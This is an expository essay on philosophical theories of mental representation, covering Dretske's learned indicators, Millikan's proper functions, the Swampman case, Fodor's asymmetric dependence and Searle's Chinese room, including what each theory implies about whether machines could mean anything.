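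*Explaining Behavior* gives learning a different role. Suppose a young bird gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous. After one or two such meals, it avoids monarchs.

Before the bird learned anything, it had an internal state, C, that occurred only when it saw a monarch. C therefore indicated a condition F, the presence of a monarch, but did not influence what the bird ate. The illness then changed the bird's brain so that C began to cause a movement M, turning away. This happened because C indicated monarchs. If C had occurred at random, illness would not have followed it regularly enough for the bird to learn.

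C now helps to control the bird's movements because it indicates monarchs, so Dretske holds that indicating monarchs has become its function. On his theory, an indicator of F that has the function of indicating F represents F. The philosopher Stephen Stich, in his summary of the theory, adds that a representation that shapes behaviour as C does is a belief, "or at least a proto-belief".

C can now be wrong. Suppose that viceroys, butterflies with markings like a monarch's, are harmless, and that one flies past. C occurs and the bird turns away, but C has failed to do its job because there is no monarch.

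Fodor's objection has less force here. A viceroy would have caused C during the learning period, but it would not have made the bird sick, so it would not have helped connect C with turning away. The illness takes the place of the teacher and involves no intentions.

It is less clear that the theory gives C one definite content. C also indicated orange and black wings, and poison. If its function is to indicate the wings, C does not misrepresent the viceroy. But C seems to have been worth connecting to the bird's movements because it indicated poison, in which case it means something closer to "poisonous" than to "monarch". As Stich says, the theory has to support a plausible account of misrepresentation, and it can do that only if the bird's history favours one of these contents.

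### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause to explain how a state's meaning could affect behaviour. When a room cools and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause, because it makes the furnace come on when it does. The structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that a fall in temperature turns on the furnace rather than, say, opening the garage door. Here, that was the electrician's wiring.

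The sight of a monarch triggers the bird to turn away. Nerve cells produce the movement, and their electrical and chemical properties explain how. But the fact that C indicated monarchs while the bird was learning is a structuring cause. It explains why C leads the bird to turn away rather than eat.

In *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, an article on whether understanding meaning is the mark of the mental, Beckermann denies that what a sign means can affect behaviour. He imagines a dog, Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. Hasso learns to run there when he hears it. The owner then starts ringing the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concludes that Hasso's behaviour depends only on the meaning he associates with the bell, not on the meaning it actually has.

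Dretske's claim is about structuring causes, so this objection does not refute it, though it would be a good one if he had claimed that the bell's present correlation with food triggers the behaviour. If the bell had never gone with food, Hasso would not run to the kitchen when he hears it. The drawback of this defence is that the fact that explains Hasso's running lies in the past, and most people who say that a belief made someone act are not talking about how she came to have the belief.

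The theory may also look circular, because C cannot get its content by gaining control of movement and also gain that control because it has that content. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, reports that Lynne Rudder Baker charged Dretske with circularity, and answers her with the idea of a "standby function". Dretske can also reply more directly that C indicated monarchs before the bird learned anything, and that this earlier relation explains how C gained control. C acquired its function, and with it the possibility of error, afterwards.

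### Why Dretske denied that computers mean anything to themselves

Dretske had already sharply distinguished people from machines in *Machines and the Mental* (1985). In a passage Dennett quotes, Dretske says that even the most sophisticated computers lack something "essential" to being a rational agent, whereas he lacks only specialised skills and knowledge.

Dretske's example was a police dog that barks or wags its tail when it smells marijuana in luggage. The smell produces a state in the dog's nervous system that means, in the natural sense, that marijuana is present, and this state makes the tail move. But Beckermann quotes Dretske as saying that "it isn't this content that wags the tail". When Dretske smells marijuana and wags a finger, he does so because of what his internal state means.

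To show that meaning could have such effects, he compared it with a difference in weight. The difference in weight between a bowling ball and a basketball is a relation, yet it tips a balance. He argued that, similarly, once a person has experienced the correlation between a ringing bell and visitors at the door, the sound affects her muscles differently.

Suppose a warehouse computer stores a pattern that stands for the number of boxes left and orders more when the number falls below ten. The pattern leads to an order because a programmer knew what it stood for and wrote the program accordingly. Its correlation with the boxes helped organise the machine only through her. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, even denies that computers do arithmetic. He holds that they manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers, and that symbols are information, in the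 true sense, only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them.

The police dog is a poor example of what computers lack, because it learned its job. Beckermann points out that a dog that has learned to run for food at the sound of a bell meets the condition Dretske illustrated with the doorbell. Under Dretske's 1988 theory, a dog that gets a reward for finding marijuana would also seem to have at least a proto-belief about it. If so, the dividing line is between systems whose internal connections arose because of what their states indicated and systems whose connections somebody else supplied, rather than between humans and everything else. A machine could in principle belong to either group.

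### What a machine would need

Dretske (1994), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, argues that to understand what thought is, we need a recipe for making a thought out of parts that are not already thoughts. A recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient. For the same reason, a recipe for thought cannot include anyone's interpretations, even those of people outside the machine. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's course notes on the essay, Dretske grants that a program like the ones Searle attacks would not create a mind, but thinks we can solve this problem.

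The recipe can start with very simple parts, since Dretske thought that even a compass has some original intentionality because it indicates the Pole but not the polar bears. *Dretske's Compass*, a paper from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out the argument in steps and examines whether everything that depends on description in this way has original intentionality. It seems not, since explanations of heart failure in mammals also depend on description, and nobody would conclude that the risk of heart failure is about anything. The compass may therefore be a useful part for a mind without being about anything itself.

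A machine's states must also be able to misrepresent, which requires them to have functions. On the 1988 theory, the machine would need internal states that indicate conditions around it and that come to control what it does because of what they indicate. The results of its actions would have to give the states this control, as illness does for the bird, rather than a programmer who already knows what the states mean. A program that someone writes line by line does not meet this condition, though a network trained on examples might.

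The condition doesn't require living tissue, and it doesn't require the machine to draw inferences, at least for the simplest beliefs. The bird acts on a state that represents a monarch without needing any further thoughts about butterflies.

### Millikan: what the users of a signal need

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) also bases its theory on functions. A thing's "proper function", in her terms, is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why things of that kind still exist. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts did so and kept animals alive to reproduce. A heart that cannot pump still has this function, just as sperm have the function of fertilising an egg although very few ever do.

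A signal connects a mechanism that produces it with one that uses it, and for Millikan the user determines what the signal means. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving at the sound helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so a slap means that there is danger.

On Millikan's theory, a beaver's tail slap could mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms. Suppose danger is present at one slap in ten. Diving takes little effort, and a predator may kill a beaver that stays put, so diving can still be worthwhile. On Dretske's theory, a state has to indicate something before it can acquire the function of indicating it, and by his standard a slap that is wrong nine times out of ten never indicated danger. Millikan requires only that slaps helped beavers by correctly signaling danger often enough to explain why beavers still use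 them.

The two theories also disagree about instinct. A moth may dive away from a bat because its species evolved to respond to the bat's cries. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske held that this evolutionary history explains why moths with such wiring exist, but that a particular moth's genes and growth explain why its own nerves are connected as they are. The moth's internal state can have an evolved function, but the state's meaning does not explain the moth's behavior in the way that the meaning of the bird's state explains the bird's. On Millikan's theory, evolved signals get their content in the same way as learned ones.

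Her theory also gives a definite answer about the bacteria. The mechanism that makes a bacterium swim uses the pull of its magnets, and swimming in the direction of the pull helped the bacterium's ancestors because it led them to oxygen-poor water. The pull therefore represents the direction of oxygen-poor water, and misrepresents it in a bacterium carried to the wrong hemisphere.

### The frog and the pellets

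When a fly passes a frog, certain cells in the frog's visual system respond and the frog snaps at the fly. It also snaps at small lead pellets that an experimenter moves past it, and swallows them. If the cells represent small dark moving things, the frog has seen the pellet correctly and then eaten something useless. If they represent flies or food, the frog has made a mistake.

A theorist who asks what the cells indicate has some reason to answer small dark moving things, since the cells respond to these most reliably. Millikan asks instead what the rest of the frog needs. Snapping and swallowing helped earlier frogs only when they put food into their stomachs, so on her account the signal represents food, and a pellet makes it false. The same would be true if the frog lived in a laboratory and met only pellets.

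Fodor, who had by then given up on natural functions, objected that evolution cannot distinguish between these contents. Nearly all the small dark moving things where frogs evolved were flies, so a frog would have got the same number of meals, and selection would have favoured it equally, whether we describe it as snapping at flies or at small dark moving things.

Millikan answers that the two descriptions do not explain the frog's success equally well. Its ancestors survived because what they swallowed was nourishing, not because it was small and dark. This seems right about the pellets, but it doesn't decide whether the signal means "fly", "food" or "insect within reach", because the flies that fed frogs fit all three descriptions. Perhaps nothing decides it, and English makes distinctions that correspond to nothing in the frog. An account of frogs could accept that, but people can believe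 that something is a fly without believing that it is food, and a theory of human thought has to account for the difference.

Human beliefs raise a further difficulty, because no ancestor of ours needed to know when Shakespeare was born. Millikan's account of the honeybee's dance suggests how functions might produce new contents. The angle of the dance varies systematically with the direction of the nectar, and other bees fly accordingly. A dance at an angle no bee has used before still represents a particular direction, because the rule connecting angles with directions helped earlier bees. Our capacities for learning and combining concepts might give new thoughts their content in a similar way, though the rules would have to be far more complicated.

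If either theory is right about its animals, a state can have content and be false even in a creature that doesn't reason with it. A philosopher who thinks that content requires inference will answer that the frog's state isn't about food, since a frog has no idea what food is. But she then needs another explanation of why the frog seems to have made a mistake when it swallows lead.

### Swampman

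Both theories make content depend on history, and the usual test of such theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecular duplicate of Davidson created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* sets out the standard argument against theories like Millikan's. Swampman would surely see, make plans and wonder how he ended up in a swamp, since he would seem to remember sitting in a seminar room a moment earlier. But he has no history of selection, so it seems representation cannot depend on one.

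Davidson used the case to argue that the duplicate would mean nothing by the sounds it made. Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, points out that Swampman has neither a history of dealings with the world, which concerned Davidson, nor an evolutionary history, which concerned her more.

On Dretske's theory, Swampman could have his first belief quite soon, once some internal state gained control of his behaviour because of what it indicated. It is harder to see how he could acquire beliefs on Millikan's theory, to the extent that what an animal learns gets its function from learning mechanisms that evolved for the purpose, because Swampman's mechanisms did not evolve.

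Defenders of both theories mostly accept that Swampman has no thoughts when he appears, and try to explain why this seems so wrong. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, we rely on the rule that whatever looks and walks like a duck is a duck. The rule works because something that looks and walks like a duck is very unlikely to be anything else. But the story stipulates that something just as unlikely has happened, so the rule gives us no reason to credit Swampman with thoughts. Our confidence that he has thoughts also weakens if we imagine him appearing on another planet, among creatures who look nothing like humans and have no culture, where his skills would not match anything around him.

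Millikan and Karen Neander have also defended the reply that Swampman does not belong to the kind of thing that has representations, just as he does not belong to the human species. We can learn about all dogs from studying a few because their shared ancestry explains why they are alike, whereas Swampman resembles us only by coincidence. This gives biologists good reason to classify him separately, but it does not show that he isn't thinking unless representation is a biological kind, which critics of these theories deny.

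In his essay on recipes, Dretske writes that someone who prints a perfect copy of a $100 bill in a basement has not made a $100 bill, because the right authority has to print it. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he imagines that lightning in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his own car, which has a faulty fuel gauge with a pointer that doesn't move. The duplicate's pointer doesn't move either, but we can't call it broken, because it isn't supposed to do anything.

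The car is a better comparison than money, because money depends on conventions and thoughts do not seem to. It raises a fair question for anyone who thinks that Swampman has beliefs from the start: what could make any of them false? A natural answer, that he thinks he was in a seminar room when he wasn't, assumes that his state already has that content and doesn't explain where the content came from.

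A more serious objection is that if Davidson's states have content and Swampman's do not, content seems to make no difference to what anybody does. Swampman would open a refrigerator when he was hungry, just as Davidson would, and the same movements of molecules would explain both actions. Dretske can reply that content is a structuring cause. Davidson's brain is connected as it is partly because of what its states indicated in the past, while Swampman's is connected in the same way by accident, so their identical behaviour has different explanations. But once a brain's present physical state is fixed, content still has no effect on what the brain will do next. Anyone who cannot accept this needs a source of content that a duplicate would have from the first moment, and Fodor went on to look for one in causal laws alone.

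## Fodor: meaning from one-way dependence between causes

Fodor wanted a theory in which a creature's present causal connections could give its thoughts content, whatever its past. He proposed one in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). It applies to the symbols of what he called the language of thought, a system of brain states that he believed works somewhat like a language. Suppose Mia has such a symbol, HORSE. Horses cause it, but so do cows on dark nights, and a causal theory has to explain why it means "horse" and not "horse or cow". Fodor answered that cows cause HORSE only because horses do.

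### The conditions

According to the theory, a simple symbol "X" means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. Things that are not Xs cause some "X"s.
3. The causal links in condition 2 depend on the link between Xs and "X"s, and that link does not depend on them.

Fodor called the relation in condition 3 asymmetric dependence. His 1990 list, reproduced in Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis*, also requires that Xs have actually caused some "X"s.

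The laws Fodor had in mind, unlike those of physics, hold only when other things are equal. In *A Theory of Reference*, Hilary Putnam compares them to the generalisations of geologists, which have the same restriction. So it can be a law that horses cause HORSE even if Mia walks past some horses without noticing them.

Condition 2 excludes effects that only one kind of thing ever produces. Such an effect could carry information about its cause, but it could never occur in error.

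Fodor also requires the dependence to hold at a single time. If horses stopped causing HORSE now, cows would have to stop causing it at the same moment. A dog trained to salivate at the sound of a bell does so only because food made it salivate during the training, but its saliva does not mean food. If food stopped making the dog salivate now, the bell might still do so.

### The horse and the cow on a dark night

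One night Mia sees a cow and takes it for a horse. We can find out whether she has made a mistake by asking what would happen if each causal link were missing.

If horses did not cause HORSE in Mia, cows would not cause it either, because a cow on a dark night causes it only by looking to her like a horse. If cows did not cause HORSE, perhaps because Mia had learned to look for horns, horses would still cause it. The link between cows and HORSE therefore depends on the link between horses and HORSE, but not the other way round, so HORSE means "horse" and Mia's thought when she sees the cow is false.

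When a symbol does cover two kinds of thing, neither causal link depends on the other. If Mia has a symbol for parents, both mothers and fathers cause it, and either link would remain if the other disappeared. The theory can therefore allow some symbols to mean "this or that" without implying that every symbol does.

Fodor can explain Mia's mistake without appealing to teachers, natural selection or anyone's interpretation of her brain. His account also avoids the objection he had made to Dretske. A cow on a dark night would have caused HORSE while Mia was still learning, but that link would also have depended on the link between horses and HORSE. Swampman could have thoughts with content almost at once, since the same laws would apply to his brain as to Davidson's. If the conditions about what has actually caused a symbol are strict, he would only have to meet a horse and mistake something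 else for one first.

Fodor also did not require thinkers to reason with a symbol for it to have content. Protons cause the symbol PROTON in a physicist's mind only through instruments and a good deal of inference. But in *Psychosemantics*, Fodor says that for his purposes "it's the existence of a reliable mind/world correlation that counts", however it comes about. On this view, reasoning may connect a thought to the thing it is about, but something other than reasoning could have made the same connection.

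### Mice and shrews

Robert Cummins doubts that the dependence runs in only one direction. In *Covariance II*, a chapter of *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), he considers someone who often mistakes shrews for mice. For MOUSE to mean "mouse", it must be true that shrews would not cause MOUSE if mice did not, and false that mice would not cause MOUSE if shrews did not.

Mice and shrews both cause MOUSE by way of a mousy look. If that look no longer caused MOUSE, neither animal would cause it. If mice lost the look, perhaps through a disfiguring disease, shrews would still cause MOUSE, and if shrews lost it, mice still would. So there is no asymmetry if we break the causal chain at the same place for both animals. Fodor gets the asymmetry only by breaking the chain after the look for mice and before the look for shrews.

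Cummins concedes he has no decisive argument against doing this, but he finds it hard to believe that a symbol means "mouse" *because* such a specially constructed pair of claims is true of it.

Fodor could reply that in both cases we should imagine the smallest change that would break the link. This rule works fairly well for the horse and the cow. Horses cause HORSE in daylight as well as in the dark, so it would take a large and peculiar change in Mia's brain to stop horses from causing HORSE while cows still did. The rule works less well for animals that look alike in any light. If a person learns to tell mice from shrews, one of the two will stop causing MOUSE. We assume it will be the shrews, but it isn't obvious that the brain would have to change more for it to be the mice. We call the first change learning and the second confusion because we already take MOUSE to mean "mouse".

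In another of Cummins's cases, a tribe needs a mouse for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. One child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and could not recognise one, but she knows that a mouse will work in the potion and a shrew will not. Shrews cause her symbol only because the tribe wants mice, and mice would cause it only because she has practised on shrews. Since neither link is more basic, the theory implies that the symbol means "mouse or shrew", when it surely means "mouse".

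Fodor replied to cases of this kind that only a person's present dispositions count, not how the person learned the symbol. But this does not seem to help with Broomhilda, who would now react to mice and shrews in the same way. She distinguishes them by what she believes about the potion, and Fodor did not want content to depend on other beliefs.

### Which possibilities are close enough

Putnam argues that the claims Fodor needs are hard to evaluate without already knowing what the symbol means. Soldiers cause people to use the word "soldier", and so do impostors in uniform. Fodor's theory requires that soldiers would still cause people to use the word if impostors did not. But as long as "soldier" means soldier, impostors will get people to call them soldiers. If they did not, the most likely explanation would be that the word meant something else, and then soldiers would not cause people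 to use it either. People might instead be able to spot every impostor, but that possibility seems more remote.

Fodor had a better answer to a similar objection from Ned Block. Block pointed out that "cow" could have meant "tree", in which case trees would have caused people to say it and cows would not. It seems to follow that trees could cause people to say "cow" even if cows did not. Fodor replied that Block was imagining two changes, one that breaks the word's link with cows and another that creates a link with trees. A world with only the first change is closer to ours, and in that world trees do not cause people to say the word.

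Mariano objects that independent causes already exist. He imagines someone who sees a tree and thinks of the letters "cow" because he remembers a tree with those letters carved into it. This may only show that the theory shouldn't be applied to letters, and Putnam sets such causes aside. But mental symbols have independent causes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports an argument by Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa that a drug or a well-placed electrode could produce almost any brain event. An electrode that produced HORSE would do so whether or not horses also produced it.

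Condition 3 could be limited to things that have actually caused the symbol, so that electrodes would not matter for most people. But once a surgeon had stimulated the right part of a patient's brain, the theory would no longer guarantee that her thoughts of horses were about horses. It is hard to see why the surgery should change what her thoughts are about.

### A horse or the look of a horse

A horse causes the symbol HORSE through patterns of light on the retina, so Fodor has to explain why the symbol means the horse and not the pattern. Suppose all horses produce a single pattern. If that pattern stopped causing HORSE, horses would stop causing it too. But if horses came to look different, they would stop causing HORSE, and the old pattern would still cause it. The connection between horses and HORSE therefore depends on the connection between the pattern and HORSE, and not the reverse,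 so by Fodor's own conditions HORSE means the pattern.

Horses produce many patterns, sounds and smells. Fodor answered that the list of such signs has no end, because people can always learn new ones, and that a simple symbol cannot mean an endless list of alternatives. This resembles Dretske's argument about the animal that learns to recognise a predator by its call.

Even if the answer rules out the list, it does not show that the link with horses is basic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, horses could change in appearance, sound and smell without breaking any link between the old signs and HORSE. Condition 3 requires these links to depend on the link with horses, but they do not. On this reasoning, HORSE would not satisfy the conditions for meaning either a horse or any particular look.

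### Unicorns, witches and "not"

No unicorn has caused anyone to think of unicorns, so the concept UNICORN cannot meet the requirement that Xs have actually caused some "X"s. Without that requirement, Fodor can argue that laws connect properties, so there could be a law that unicorns cause UNICORN even though no unicorns exist, just as there can be laws about how a machine nobody has built would behave.

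This will not work for Vulcan, a planet that some nineteenth-century astronomers believed in, because laws connect properties and Vulcan would have been an individual. Fodor can say that such symbols are built from simpler ones, as UNICORN might be built from symbols for a horse and a horn. Putnam argues that witches are harder, because to say what they would cause if they existed, we have to imagine beings with real magical powers, and no law of nature covers those.

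Putnam also imagines a word, "superbillionaire", for anyone with at least a hundred billion dollars. If the few people this rich kept their wealth secret, they might never cause anyone to use the word, but it would still refer to them. Fodor could say that they would cause its use if people knew the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on what the word means. Fodor could also exclude words that have definitions from his theory, though Putnam replies that we have to interpret a language before we can tell which words those are.

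Another case is an error that everyone always makes. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici imagines people who think of heaviness as belonging to an object in itself, so that anything heavy on earth would be just as hard to lift on the moon. Nothing has such a property, but the same objects on earth regularly cause the thought that they are heavy. On a causal theory, it seems that the thought must either be about some real property these objects share, and so be true, or have no content. Neither answer explains why these people would expect the object to be hard to lift on the moon.

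Addition and negation cannot cause anything, so a causal theory does not explain what symbols for "plus" and "not" mean. Causal theorists usually reply that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so these symbols may get their content from something else. One obvious candidate is how people reason with them. So even if Fodor is right about HORSE, a creature may need to draw inferences to think "not".

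### Does the dependence come from meaning?

Several critics accept that cows cause HORSE only because horses do, but say this is because HORSE means "horse". HORSE is an electrical and chemical event in the brain, and many things could presumably cause one. It would be surprising if cows could do so only because horses can, unless Mia mistook the cow for a horse. But that explanation assumes that she has thoughts about horses.

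Fodor replied that the theory only needs the dependence to exist. Its conditions contain no words such as "means" or "about", and what explains the dependence is a further question. He said the same about the mechanisms that connect protons with PROTON. Psychologists may describe those mechanisms as drawing inferences, but the theory can be stated without describing them that way.

Cummins thinks Fodor's theory avoids the word "meaning" without explaining meaning. The kind of psychology Fodor accepts explains why horses reliably cause HORSE by referring to what the person knows about horses, which is already a matter of representation. Cummins compares the theory to a definition of "caloric" as whatever a lit stove increases in a pan of tap water. The definition identifies caloric without using the word "temperature", but we still don't know what caloric is.

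Forged banknotes depend on real ones in a similar way. Shopkeepers accept forged notes only because they accept real ones, and would still accept real ones if nobody forged any. We can state this dependence without saying what money is, but it exists because people understand money and forgers take advantage of that. Likewise, we can't tell from the dependence in Mia's brain alone whether it produces meaning or results from it. To show that causes alone can make a thought be about horses, Fodor would need to explain how the dependence could arise in a brain that did not yet represent anything.

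Later causal theories have tried to do without asymmetric dependence. Artiga (2012) describes Jesse Prinz's theory, on which a concept means the kind of thing that originally caused it and with which it lawfully covaries. If Mia acquired HORSE from horses, the concept means horses and not cows, but its content again depends on history.

In Robert Rupert's theory, a symbol means the natural kind that has caused it in the largest share of a person's encounters with that kind. Suppose HORSE has occurred in four of someone's six encounters with donkeys, all three with horses, and one of four with cows. Donkeys have caused it most often, but horses have caused it at the highest rate, so it means "horse". A difficulty is that the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a small child think of pigs more dependably than real pigs do.

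### Contents that are too coarse

Wherever there is a horse, there are also undetached parts of a horse, such as a leg still joined to its body, and a brief stage in a horse's life. W. V. Quine used examples like these to argue that a translator could never be sure which of them a foreign word meant. The examples are also a problem for Fodor, because anything that breaks the link between horses and HORSE also breaks the link between undetached horse parts and HORSE, and vice versa. Fodor's conditions therefore give no reason to prefer either content, even though people think about horses without thinking about their undetached parts.

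Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* defends theories of this kind as real progress. In the comments, Egan says that none of them provides content as fine-grained as mental representation is supposed to have, and she doubts that "minor tweaks" will help. Daniel Weiskopf agrees, and thinks the problem probably can't be solved using only what these theories allow.

Dan Ryder replies that if the problem affected theories of content, it would affect explanation in general. Protons attract electrons, and nobody worries that undetached parts of protons might be doing it instead. If some ways of dividing up the world really explain more than others, a theory of content can use them. Ryder was defending theories based on functions, but Fodor could say the same about laws. The reply seems reasonable for undetached parts, but it does not help with the horse and its look,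 since both help explain how Mia sees.

Fodor tried to rule out undetached parts in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) by considering how a thinker combines symbols with "and". Weiskopf, citing a paper by Gary Gates, thinks that neither this solution nor its most plausible variants work. Even if the solution worked, it would make content depend partly on how a thinker reasons.

Egan goes further in her paper on mental content. She imagines a mechanism in the visual system whose states vary with the edges of objects on earth. On a planet where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism varies with shadows and still helps its owner see. A scientist could say that the mechanism represents edges on earth and shadows on the other planet, or that it represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows, on both planets. Either description fits the causal facts. Egan thinks scientists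 choose between such descriptions according to which ability they want to explain and what their readers will find easy to follow.

She also holds that a causal link would not be enough to give a state content, even if it picked out one thing, because content depends on how the system uses the state. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports that philosophers of cognitive science widely believe that causal and informational links alone cannot account for content.

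### What a machine would need

A machine could satisfy Fodor's conditions if it had an internal state that horses caused as a matter of natural law, perhaps through a camera. Other things would also have to cause that state sometimes, but only because horses did. The machine would not need living tissue, an evolutionary past or the ability to reason. It would not need to have learned anything either, so a network whose weights had the right values by chance could meet the conditions as well as a trained one.

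*Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997) sets out an argument that if content consists in lawful relations to the world, no computation is sufficient for it. On that view, if two computers ran the same program but only one had suitable connections to horses, only that one would have a state that meant "horse".

In a machine, engineers could break the causal links that Fodor asks us to imagine breaking. Suppose a network that recognises animals in pictures has a state caused by horses, and also by cows in poor light. Further training could stop cows from causing it and leave the response to horses intact. Disabling the part of the network that detects horse-like outlines would probably stop both responses. But engineers might also train the network to respond to badly lit cows and not to horses, and the cow link would then remain without the horse link. Which of these changes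 is smallest determines whether the dependence is asymmetric. Engineers could measure how far each one alters the weights, but Fodor's theory does not specify that measure.

The camera also makes it unclear whether the network represents horses or only how they look, since every horse affects it through a pattern of pixels. Adding a microphone would give the machine more signs of a horse, as Mia has, but the links from those signs would still not depend on the link from horses. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which applies Fodor's problem to neural networks, concludes that a causal theory must also consider what a representation does within the larger system. A language model trained only on text is connected to horses less directly, only through what people have written about them.

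## Searle: why running a program is not enough for meaning

Fodor held that thinking is computation, in which a brain manipulates symbols according to their form, and that the symbols get their content from causal links to the world. John Searle rejected both ideas. He argued that something could run any program without understanding the symbols it manipulates, and that connecting it to a camera would not give it that understanding.

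### The man in the room

Searle's example was a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention whether he ate it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored general information about restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand it. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

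In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols by shape and choosing which to pass back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program, and the symbols he passes back answers to the questions. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages seem equally good to them, but he understands only the English.

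Before Searle, others had imagined people carrying out programs they did not understand. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 about a "paper machine", a set of written instructions for playing chess that someone could follow without knowing the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 Russian story in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours. They learn the next day that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

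### The argument and what follows from it

Searle's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Form is not sufficient for content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

A program is formal in that it handles symbols only by their shapes, regardless of what they stand for or what the machine is made of. A belief, however, is the belief it is because of its content, which people can express in different languages. The Chinese room supports the third premise because the man has all the symbols and rules a computer would have and still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

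Searle denies only that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He says a machine obviously could think, because people are biological machines. An artificial machine could also think if it duplicated the relevant causes. Even a digital computer could think, if "digital computer" just means anything that can be described as running a program, since brains can be described that way too. In the magazine article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle allows that someone might one day build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

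So the argument leaves open the possibility that some computers understand. A computer is a physical object with properties besides its program, and one of those might matter to understanding. Searle did claim that Schank's computer understood nothing because, he argued, it had nothing more than the man has when he answers in Chinese. But this assumes that the computer's circuits contribute nothing to understanding, which the four steps above don't establish.

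Searle also points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand. This comparison is persuasive if understanding is like rain. But if a computer follows Turing's chess instructions and beats a human opponent, it is much less obvious that it has only simulated a game of chess. Defenders of strong AI think understanding is more like chess in this respect.

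### Whether the whole system understands

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese because he is only part of the system that does. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, without the room. He would then contain the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

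In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) compares this man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr Jekyll, since the two share one body. McCarthy agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but thinks that the process does, provided that it meets certain other conditions for understanding.

Searle had considered a similar suggestion, that part of the man understands Chinese. The part that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, he says, but the supposed Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit it with understanding, he argues, is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the question in dispute. He adds that we can also describe a stomach as processing information, though nobody thinks stomachs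 understand anything.

David Cole argues that the answers in Chinese would not be the man's own. If the people outside asked "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies would reflect a history and opinions that came from the program. A single program might answer in Chinese as one person and in Korean as another, each denying any knowledge of the other's language. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a distinct "virtual" mind and not to whoever or whatever runs the program.

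Searle infers that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does either. This inference seems invalid. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although we can't solve them ourselves. In a similar objection, a letter in The New York Review of Books says the claim is that the whole system has powers the man lacks, not that the bits of paper give his brain new ones.

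But this shows only that Searle hasn't ruled out that the system understands. People who think it does also need to explain what connects the system's word for hamburgers with hamburgers, and calling the understander a system or a virtual mind doesn't explain that.

### A robot with a man in its head

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, or have talked to people who have. The robot reply is meant to give the computer a similar connection to hamburgers by putting it inside a robot that can find them with a camera and pick them up.

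Searle first observes that this reply gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he passes out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching symbols. He concludes that this work gives him no thoughts about hamburgers, and that the robot has no thoughts at all.

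Fodor replied to Searle in 1980, several years before he published his own theory of content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs. But he believed a computer with the right causal links to the world could have beliefs about it. He thought that a link passing through a man in the robot's head was the wrong kind, and that Searle had no grounds for concluding from this one case that no link would work. Fodor accepted that nobody yet knew which links were right.

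Searle answered by supposing that egg foo yung, a Chinese-American omelette, really does cause the symbol for it to appear in the room. The man has no way of knowing this, and Searle held that the causal connection therefore gives the symbol no meaning.

This answer seems to demand too much. Mia doesn't know which event in her brain is caused by horses. If she had to know that horses caused it before it could mean "horse", she would already need to be able to think about horses. Searle could reply that she needs to know only what she is thinking of, not what happens in her brain. She knows this when she thinks of a horse, but the man doesn't know what the Chinese symbols mean. However, Fodor's claim was about the robot, and the man is doing the work of one of its components. We wouldn't expect him to need to know what the symbols mean for the robot to understand them, just as we don't expect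 Mia's nerve cells to know what she is thinking of.

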